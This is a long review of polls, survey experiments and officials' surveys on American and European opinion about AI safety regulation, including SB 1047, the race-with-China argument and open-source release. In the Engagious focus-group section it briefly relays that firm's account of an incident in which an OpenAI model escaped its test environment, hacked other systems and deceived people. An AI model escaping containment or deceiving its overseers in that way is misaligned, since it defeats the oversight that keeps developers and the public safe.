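The wording of AIPI's question favors the cautious side. Its careful option was to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could choose it for that reason. Gallup's question did not mention China and combined safety with data security, which is popular in its own right. But Schmidt's group has pressed for faster American progress in AI, so it had little reason to want this result. Change Research's 2026 question is the most direct test of the race argument.

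Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported in Semafor on a March poll in which more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. This compares separate ratings, so people did not necessarily have to choose, though some readers might mistake it for a trade-off question. Jones gives neither the question wording nor the sample size. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers' organizations that wants copyright protection, commissioned the poll.

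People can call leadership important and still choose safety without contradicting themselves. Someone who rates leadership 7 out of 10 and safety 9 would be among RAND's 72 percent who rated leadership at 6 or more, and also among the majority who chose rules when Change Research made them pick. Change Research found both views in the same March 2025 survey, in which a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development.

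These trade-off questions include the industry's premise that rules might make the country lose its lead, and people still chose the rules. Their answers are stronger evidence against the race argument than a simple majority for regulation. But the questions do not specify how strict the rules would be or how far ahead China would get, and people can easily give up something abstract in a survey. An actual Chinese breakthrough could change many answers.

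Some voters accept a version of the race argument. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption. The poll tested public statements about AI without naming the speakers. The institute stressed the industry's weak showing, but more voters nationally agreed (35 percent) than disagreed (21 percent) with David Sacks's statement that the country should "do everything we can to help our companies win", which meant removing red tape. Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation divided voters almost evenly, at 32 to 31 percent. The most popular statement was Pope Leo's call for AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment, which 60 percent agreed with.

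### Three polls on one California bill

The 2024 fight over SB 1047, the California safety bill, is the clearest example of how question wording can affect poll results. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which supported the bill, published its questions in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, commissioned a poll from the firm Bold Decision, and Rosenblatt (2024) reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. After critics accused AIPI of bias, its director wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

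| | AI Policy Institute | Chamber of Commerce (Rosenblatt) | Joint wording (AI Policy Institute and Ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and sample, 2024 | July 9; 1,000 Californians | August 9–12; 1,005 likely voters | September 13–14; 1,018 likely voters |
| What the bill would do | Make companies "conduct safety tests" and face liability for catastrophes if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | Create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and expose "small startup companies" to fines of tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
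| Argument for | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Argument against | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving with investment and jobs | More centralized power in the industry, harm to open-source AI |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

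Net support was 39 points in AIPI's July poll and minus 18 points in the Chamber's poll a month later, a gap of 57 points. The samples differed slightly, and legislators were still amending the bill, but neither could plausibly explain a gap that large.

The Chamber's question was misleading as well as one-sided. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, which excluded small start-ups. The Chamber replied that its question used language from the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the survey a push poll. Push polls are usually campaign calls disguised as surveys, but Bold Decision interviewed a real sample.

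Just before this question, the Chamber also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asked them to rate how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Someone who has just called leadership very important will find it awkward to support a law that supposedly drives companies away.

AIPI's question was fairer because it included a strong case against the bill. The joint poll confirms this, since support was three points higher with wording that a skeptic had helped write. Other polls from the bill's supporters reported higher support, including 77 percent among Californians. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80 percent wanted the governor to sign it, but the sample was national, so most respondents lived outside California.

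Pollsters call these sponsor effects. A sponsor can shape what a poll appears to show without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, their order and which results to publicize. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber gave its headline result to a Politico newsletter before publishing the full poll. A sponsor's interest is therefore a reason to read the question closely, but it does not by itself show that the question is biased.

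Support in the joint poll weakened as people learned more. After reading further arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed more with the bill's proponents and 28 percent with its opponents. When the pollsters added the names of prominent supporters and critics, the split was 48 to 33. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House. The margin shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The questions are not identical, so this is only weak evidence that opponents gained from a longer debate.

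### Weak opinions and easy agreement

Few people had studied SB 1047, so many were forming an opinion as they answered poll questions about it. AIPI's July poll provides good evidence of this. When "not sure" was an option, 38 percent chose it on whether their legislators should vote for the bill, and 34 percent on whether the governor should sign it. Another question, with no "not sure" option, asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Almost everyone picked an answer, and 60 percent chose "just right". Many respondents therefore apparently rated the bill's strictness without having a view on whether it should pass.

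Such opinions also carry little political weight. When asked how a legislator's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote, 47 percent of respondents said it would make no difference. A similar problem appears in a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany about AI and the European Union's planned law, which Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed in *Understanding support for AI regulation*. People who sought out information were the most likely to have heard of the law, and support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people considered the planned rules adequate.

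People's general preferences about AI regulation are firmer than their views of a particular bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, surveyed 1,601 Californians in summer 2025, almost a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Respondents wanted government to require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and provide plans for preventing harm, and their views differed little by party.

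Agree-or-disagree questions also inflate support for whatever the pollster proposes, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement. In 2018, 82 percent of Americans endorsed the statement that AI, robots or both should be carefully managed, which is easy to agree with. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied which of these the statement mentioned, and the answers hardly changed.

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 percent for national security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. When asked to agree or disagree, between 82 and 86 percent of respondents agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under human control. These statements covered different proposals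 from the oversight questions, so people's tendency to agree with statements explains only part of the higher support.

The choice of alternatives mattered as much. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent of voters supported banning a local data center. Support fell to 38 percent when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. Advocates of a ban and advocates of safeguards could both cite this survey accurately.

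Polls on the pace of AI also differ in the answers they offer. In a May 2024 AIPI poll, 83 percent said that progress should go slower and 17 percent said faster, the only two answers offered. In February 2026, Pew also let people choose "about the right pace" or "not sure", and 63 percent said that AI was advancing too quickly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll from the autumn. Pew and AP-NORC are independent, have no stake in the answer, and came within a point of each other, so about 64 percent is the more reliable figure.

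Public opinion on preemption also depends on the alternatives offered. The Chamber asked whether AI safety policy belonged at the federal or state level, and 51 percent said federal against 25 percent for state. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules. In AIPI's 2026 survey, half of voters would let states act until Congress passed rules, 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Many people apparently favor a national standard but not a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them. The industry can truthfully cite a majority for federal rules, but not as support for preemption alone.

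### Almost no polling on open-source release

Pollsters have asked about China repeatedly, but hardly ever about open models or "democratizing" AI. The most direct question is in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* of 1,053 people from May 2024. The question presented the argument that open-sourcing powerful models "democratizes AI" and spreads its benefits and power beyond a few entities, and the opposing argument that bad actors could use such models to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. Fifteen percent wanted to open-source powerful models, 56 percent did not, and 29 percent didn't know. Democrats were more favorable (25 percent) than Republicans (5 percent).

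That wording favored the opponents. It contrasted an abstract benefit with biological weapons, and it described open models as ones with public code, although the weights matter more. In the same poll, 66 percent said AI policy should put keeping dangerous models from bad actors ahead of providing AI's benefits to everyone, and 19 percent put sharing the benefits first, though most people presumably want both.

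The democratization argument won more support when Ball helped to write the question. In the joint SB 1047 poll, 31 percent of likely California voters worried more about power concentrating in Big Tech and closed models, about twice the share who wanted open-source release in AIPI's own poll. Another 54 percent worried more about malicious users. The poll's main question on SB 1047 included a warning that the bill could centralize power and harm open-source AI, but 62 percent still supported the bill.

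AIPI was involved in all of these questions and asked them in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss made open models familiar to more people. There is no trend data, so it is unclear whether the argument has gained support since. Repeating the May 2024 question would at least show whether the share who don't know has fallen from 29 percent.

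## Experiments that test the arguments on people

In the poll Swartz reported, most voters preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of giving China the lead. Polls like this measure what people think after whatever messaging they have already heard, while randomized experiments can test whether a particular argument changes minds. Since 2018, several teams have run such experiments on messages about AI, but most tested claims about AI's benefits and dangers, and few tested the arguments developers make against safety regulation.

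### Messages about rivalry

Zhang and Dafoe ran an early test of the race argument in their June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, gives the design. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

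- The "pro-nationalist" article said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
- The "risks of arms race" article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "one common humanity" article gave the same warning, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

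All four groups then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the race. The other called for cooperation with China, including common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

People weakly agreed with both statements, and the pro-nationalist article made no clear difference to either answer. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. GovAI doesn't explain that percentage, but it most likely describes a fall in the average agreement score, which is much less dramatic than 27 in every 100 people changing their answer. About 13 percent of each group answered "don't know", according to GovAI's appendix, so the article did not just make people reluctant to answer.

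The result is fragile. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if no article had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). Hawking's warning about the same catastrophic war had little effect, which is another reason for caution. The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so the experiment could measure only the pro-nationalist article's additional effect.

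*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports a clearer effect. In its experiment, Chinese internet users who were reminded of the competition in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, became more willing to share their data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. This is the best experimental evidence that rivalry can loosen people's norms about what is acceptable. But choosing to share one's own data is different from opposing a law that binds companies, and people whose country is under sanctions may react more strongly than Americans would.

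In *One Schema, Two Verdicts*, Cheng (2026) argues that the same nationalist feelings can make people reject foreign AI and support domestic AI. If so, a message about Chinese models could improve American developers' image without changing anyone's view of safety rules.

A randomized experiment has also tested the race argument on lawmakers. In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some emails stressed technological competition and others stressed ethics. Within each theme, some told a story and others offered expert information, while a control group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

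Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report that stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control email and expert information by 28 percent. Competition and ethics framings did equally well. Their summary for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes a story about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The increases are relative, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the control email, a 34 percent rise would mean between 13 and 14. Opening a link about China does not commit a legislator to a position, so the experiment shows which stories get attention but not whether they change votes.

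A British test more closely resembled companies' advertising. The communications consultancy Teneo surveyed 2,004 adults in early 2026 and randomly gave five-sixths of them one of five arguments for AI, each about 150 words long. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports how many people then supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

| Argument | Support |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% |
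| AI will make Britain a global success, and the country cannot afford to lag behind | 48% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% |
| AI will revolutionize public services | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI can be developed safely, with clear rules and strong safeguards | 45% |

Only the public services argument made a statistically significant difference. Among people who liked it, the most common reason was shorter waits in the National Health Service, which 27 percent mentioned. The argument about lagging behind gained three points. With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is between seven and eight points, so the true effect could be anything from a modest loss to a gain of about 10 points. That argument did not mention China, and the question was about the use of AI, which a person can support while wanting strict rules. Teneo also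 sells advice on messaging, so it benefits from a finding that the right message matters.

### Optimistic and pessimistic messages

The shortest messages have the smallest effects. A 2021 study by Bingaman and colleagues showed some Americans a single sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and others a sentence saying that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. Some also saw pictures, including frightening AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people shown no sentence, 59 percent after the hopeful one and 55 percent after the frightening one.

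In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested mock news articles on 3,165 Americans. One article, of 426 words, described what AI could do for health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another, of 405 words, described what could go wrong in the same areas. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. All participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

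The 426-word optimistic article made beliefs about AI's effects 0.40 points more positive, and the pessimistic one made them 0.80 points more negative. The optimistic article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the pessimistic one lowered it by 0.67. (The paper reports the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.) The pessimistic article raised the average rating of how important it is for the federal government to regulate AI by 0.21 points, but the optimistic one did not lower it.

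A shift of 0.21 on a 7-point scale is easier to understand as a number of people. Here are 100 invented people, before and after one in four of those below the top of the scale moves up by one point.

| Answer (1 = not at all important, 7 = extremely important) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 4.92 |
| After | 3 | 4 | 7 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 22 | 5.13 |

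Twenty-one people have moved, which raises the average by 0.21. Five of them went from the neutral midpoint to the side that calls regulation important, which grows from 64 people to 69. Two went from the unimportant side to the midpoint. The other 14 moved within their own side, mostly from thinking regulation important to thinking it more important. The important side could gain more or fewer people if the starting answers were different, or if only people who already had strong views moved, but a gain of about five people in 100 is a reasonable estimate.

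The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This excluded people who didn't read it, but it also removed impatient people from the two article groups and not from the control group, so the groups were no longer quite alike.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found the same pattern on a narrower subject. They gave 2,142 Americans short texts on how AI could save energy, short texts on how much energy it consumes, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points, and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less, falling by 4.2 points after the positive texts and rising by 5.4 after the negative ones. On a scale that covers 200 points, a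 rise of 5.4 is like a rise of 0.16 on the 7-point scale.

Even these effects on regulation are uncertain, because Brodeur and his colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a change in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Under the more common two-sided test, neither change would be significant at the 5 percent level. The positive texts had a much larger effect on subsidies, raising support for government funding of AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. If that holds for other subjects, optimistic messages may help companies more in seeking public money than in avoiding rules.

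The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), was preregistered and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read a three-paragraph statement from an invented politician, or no statement. An optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. A pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced one mentioned both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

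Among people given no statement, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered the share by 2.6 points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The balanced result is close to the sum of the other two (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1), as would be expected if the two arguments had separate effects. The optimistic statement had an effect only on people who had started out pessimistic. It did not lower support for specific rules on technology companies. If anything, all three statements raised that support slightly.

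| Experiment | What people answered | After an optimistic message | After a pessimistic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State, 2024 | How important federal regulation of AI is, 1 to 7 | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Support for environmental regulation of AI companies, −100 to 100 | −4.2, possibly chance | +5.4, borderline |
| Battiston and colleagues | Whether politicians should intervene, yes or no | −2.6 percentage points | +6.7 percentage points |

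In all three experiments, the pessimistic message had the larger effect on support for government action. This favors campaigns for regulation over companies that want to talk the public out of it. But each message combined several claims, and the pessimistic messages may have been better written. None of the experiments measured support for testing, disclosure or liability rules for developers of advanced models.

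Battiston and colleagues also asked people to choose among petitions on the website Change.org, and here the optimistic message helped its side more than the pessimistic one did. It cut the share willing to sign any petition by 3 percentage points, mostly by discouraging people from signing the pessimistic petition. The pessimistic message changed people's opinions but didn't make them more willing to sign. In Culpepper's account of quiet politics, business does best when voters aren't paying attention, so a message that calms people down could help a developer more than one that wins them over. However, the petition result measures stated intentions, and although almost 43 percent of people said they would sign, only about 3 percent did.

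Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings of human extinction help the companies by distracting people from the harm that AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. Concern about present harms stayed higher than concern about catastrophe and did not consistently fall. In one experiment, people seemed to rate the impact of present harms lower after reading about extinction, but this did not happen in a later, larger one.

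### Who changes their mind, and whom they believe

In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) found that news about how technology would affect jobs had a modest effect on support for regulation on average, but a strong one among people who knew more about technology. These people may have been better able to see what the news meant for them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people who knew more about AI also supported regulating it more. Neither finding suggests that teaching people about AI would make them more supportive of light regulation.

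People may also respond more to a personal threat than to a general one. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxes on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

It is less clear whether the messenger matters. Brodeur and his colleagues attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, and this affected only one of the many answers they measured, a preference about refrigerators. But scientists and journalists are both outsiders to the AI industry. None of the experiments that asked about regulation attributed its message to an AI company, although companies make the arguments that this debate is about. The same message could be less persuasive coming from OpenAI, or the source might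 make no difference, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulation.

### Why optimistic claims failed in focus groups

The research firm Engagious studied reactions to AI messages in July and August 2026, in separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, which record listeners' reactions as a message plays. According to Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges*, the firm uses these reactions to refine the wording.

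Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares a "pro-safety" script with what it calls the "opposition" script. It also tests a list of policies that includes government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and letting states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing. It does not name the client or give the number of participants, though the materials suggest that the client wanted stronger rules. The findings are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide because there was no control group, and because a firm looking for the best argument for one side may be inclined to find one.

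Participants did not believe the opposition script's techno-optimistic claims that AI would bring exponential improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy, and would solve its own energy problem. They also doubted its claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, a phrase that resembles one in Andreessen's 2023 essay. This fits Teneo's result, in which the promise of better public services persuaded more people than the promise that everyone would be better off. The promise of prosperity was also the least believable of the five arguments Teneo tested. People may accept only modest claims from this industry.

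Some conservative men in the groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. The industry's race argument rests on almost the same premise, but most of these men went on to support a binding international agreement instead of light regulation at home, a response that polls do not capture.

In July, the pro-safety script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but conservatives hardly at all. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the "Hugging Face" incident, in which, by its account, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious reports that it had a sizable persuasive effect. The firm also made other changes to the script, such as dropping the claim that AI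 makes people dumber, so it cannot be sure which change worked.

People can also like a message without being persuaded by it. Teneo's participants found the argument about safeguards among the most believable and relevant, but those who read it supported AI at the same level as the control group. The technology professionals Teneo surveyed were also poor judges of what persuades the public. Only about one in five picked the public services argument as the most effective, about the share expected from guessing.

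### Replies, repetition and time

People in these experiments usually read one side's arguments once and answered questions immediately. Public debate differs in all three ways, and political scientists have studied each difference on other topics.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, showed people arguments about subjects such as a plan to limit urban growth, and varied how strong the arguments were, how often people saw them and whether the other side replied. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. Repeating an argument mattered less than its strength, and a weak argument could push people the other way when they also saw a strong opposing one. If that applies to AI, a race argument that persuades people when tested alone could have no effect in a campaign where Public First's advertisements answer it. It could still matter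 where people hear only one side.

The order and timing of the arguments also matter. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks and found that most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. Battiston and colleagues provide the best evidence of fading on AI. They questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the experiment and found no remaining differences in demand for political intervention. A group that size could have been too small to detect a lasting effect of 2.6 points, which was the optimistic statement's original effect, but would probably have been large enough to detect the pessimistic statement's 6.7 points. The American election and the collapse of Germany's government also happened between the two surveys, and may have displaced what people had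 read.

The effects of advertising also fade quickly. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) studied a campaign for governor of Texas that let researchers randomize when and where its television advertisements ran. The advertisements had a strong effect, but it was mostly gone within about a week. The effects of longer arguments seem to last longer. *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that a single opinion article moved readers by about half a point on a 7-point scale, and that an effect remained a month later. Policy elites in the study were only slightly harder to persuade than the general public. Essays and opinion articles therefore look like a better investment for a company than television advertisements, at least when the target is elite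 opinion.

The average political advertisement changes opinion little, even at first. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a 5-point scale and vote choice by less than one percentage point. Advertisements about AI may change opinion more, because many voters have weak views on AI policy, whereas they had strong views of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

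Experiments that require people to read a message once may also exaggerate the effect of messaging. Battiston and colleagues did not even let people continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, and about 41 percent made at least one mistake. Few people who scroll past a sponsored video give it that much attention.

Experiments can also understate the effects of messaging. For years, people have heard from executives, presidents and television news that America must beat China, and they may hear it most often from politicians they trust. Repetition can make a claim feel familiar and therefore true, and over time it may determine which questions journalists ask. A 15-minute experiment misses these effects. It is also hard to find a control group that hasn't already heard the argument. If years of repetition have already persuaded everyone who can be persuaded, an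 experiment that shows people one more article will find no effect, even though the argument worked. The pro-nationalist article's failure in 2018 could mean that the race argument is weak or that people had already absorbed it.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a randomized test of whether the race argument, the open-source argument or the "patchwork" argument (that companies can't cope with a different AI law in every state) makes people more likely to oppose safety regulation. Given how much both sides spent on their campaigns in 2026, they have probably run such tests privately.

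Some published work comes close to testing whether the arguments persuade people. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey paired most policies with the strongest objection to each, which shows how many people still choose the policy when they see both. It does not show how many people the objection swayed, because that requires a comparable group that never saw it. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a test in which voters rated anonymous quotations from Altman and others in random order. Random order keeps any one quotation from always benefiting from its position, but the ratings measure agreement, and Teneo's results suggest that agreement is not a reliable measure of persuasion.

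The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers would randomly divide a national sample into eight groups, each reading articles of about 400 words:

- One group would read a neutral article on how companies train AI models.
- Three groups would read the race, open-source or patchwork argument against a safety law.
- Three more would read one of those arguments followed by the best reply to it.
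- One group would read only the case for the law.

Half of each group would see a real company's name on the article. Everyone would then answer the same three questions. The first might be whether the law should require developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous abilities before release. The second would be whether Congress should override state laws, since people could reject the argument about the AI race but accept the one about a patchwork of state laws. The third would be how much the issue affects their vote. The researchers would ask all three questions again a month later.

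The experiment would need to be large, because the effects are probably small. A common rule of thumb puts the size of each group at 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the expected share of people who say yes and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With 65 percent support and a difference of three points, that is about 4,000 people per group, or 32,000 across eight groups. At a few dollars a person, the experiment would cost a small fraction of what the super PACs spent on the midterms.

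A more lifelike version could copy *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on American views of China that imitated TikTok. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch real videos from Chinese state media, from pro-China influencers or on unrelated subjects, then invited them to sign a petition criticizing the Chinese government. The same method could test Build American AI's sponsored videos about Chinese AI, with a petition for or against a safety bill at the end.

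Lawmakers are harder to study because there are so few of them. By the same rule of thumb, even if all 535 members of Congress took part in an experiment with just two groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

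## Surveys and interviews of lawmakers, staff and officials

There are too few lawmakers for large experiments, so researchers mostly learn what officials think through surveys and interviews. Few officials respond, and those who do probably care more about AI than those who don't.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). Only 129 of them, or 1.8 percent, answered. They came from 44 states. The six states with no respondents were Delaware, Indiana, Nevada, New Jersey, Texas and California, where most American AI developers are based. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would be almost nine points for the whole group and about 15 points for its 43 or so Democrats.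 Many of the offices had also just received emails about competition or ethics in an earlier experiment by the Schiffs.

Sixty-five percent of these legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two views, 73 percent picked the one that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern. The other view was that AI has tremendous benefits for innovation and that its risks "will not be too difficult to address", a dismissive wording that few politicians would want to endorse.

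The parties disagreed about how to regulate. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans chose formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8 percent preferred to let the industry regulate itself. The survey item closest to safety regulation, a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, had 45 percent support, again with no clear party difference.

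Legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans placed private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did, a gap of two places if rankings were spread evenly from first to seventh. This openness to business predates the AI super PACs by more than three years, so the companies' recent campaigns did not create it.

### How AI bills became partisan

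Jacobson and her colleagues also studied the testimony, speeches and votes on four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican legislator named Chaney wanted to regulate software that courts use to decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied this. Chaney then stressed that the software was a "black box" nobody could see inside, and dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The bill passed unanimously. One of its strongest supporters was the trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened.

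In 2019 both parties in Illinois backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, a requirement to report applicants' race to the state had less Republican support. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote over the objections of ten insurance associations. A 2022 Colorado law restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

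Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties had no settled positions on AI, so sponsors could attach it to whichever older subject gave them the best chance, a tactic they call subsystem shopping. In Idaho, Chaney weakened the bill when he changed his argument, so either the new framing or the weaker bill could have won the votes. The researchers chose only laws that passed, which leaves out any bill that an argument helped to defeat. None of the four laws covered developers of advanced models, and AI developers hardly took part in the debates. The researchers say that developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated.

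### Local officials and congressional aides

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected county, city and township officials before and after the release of ChatGPT, with 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

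The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the attention that followed were the cause, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out others. Democrats and Republicans expected mostly similar harms and benefits from AI, so they shared what Entman calls a definition of the problem, but they differed on the remedy.

The local officials surveyed help shape state laws, so their answers are useful. However, they do not write rules for OpenAI or Google, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not. People who feel uninformed have more reason to defer to experts, and such deference is one of Culpepper's conditions for quiet influence.

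The 2026 CNCT Capitol Pulse survey asked congressional aides who should regulate AI. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57 percent favored a mix of federal and state rules, and 37 percent wanted only federal regulation, the option closest to President Trump's position. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers.

That result is surprising in a Congress where Republicans have led the push for preemption, but it should be read with caution. HillFaith, a Christian website for congressional staff, gives neither the number of aides who answered nor the response rate, so readers can't tell whether the sample included the committee staff who draft AI bills. The site calls the popular option "a reasonable combination", and if the questionnaire also used that phrase, the wording encouraged aides to choose it. The option is also vague. An aide who wanted Congress to override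 state rules on advanced models but leave children's safety to the states could choose it.

Ohio's state legislators were less certain. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous March 2026 poll that 40 of the 132 members answered, a far better response rate than in the national survey. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation and 7 percent wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 40 percent state regulation and 8 percent none, and the rest were undecided. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 7 percent one person. Still, the Republicans' answers suggest that the White House's case against state laws had not persuaded its own party's state legislators, who would lose power under preemption.

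### Officials and the public

No survey has asked officials and the public the same questions at the same time, but a few questions are similar enough to compare.

| Subject | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs careful management | Jacobson and colleagues: 96% of state legislators (2021–22) | Zhang and Dafoe: 82% (2018) |
| Mood before and after ChatGPT | Hatz and colleagues: AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative, 35% (2022) and 55% (2023) | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited, 38% (2022) and 52% (2023) |
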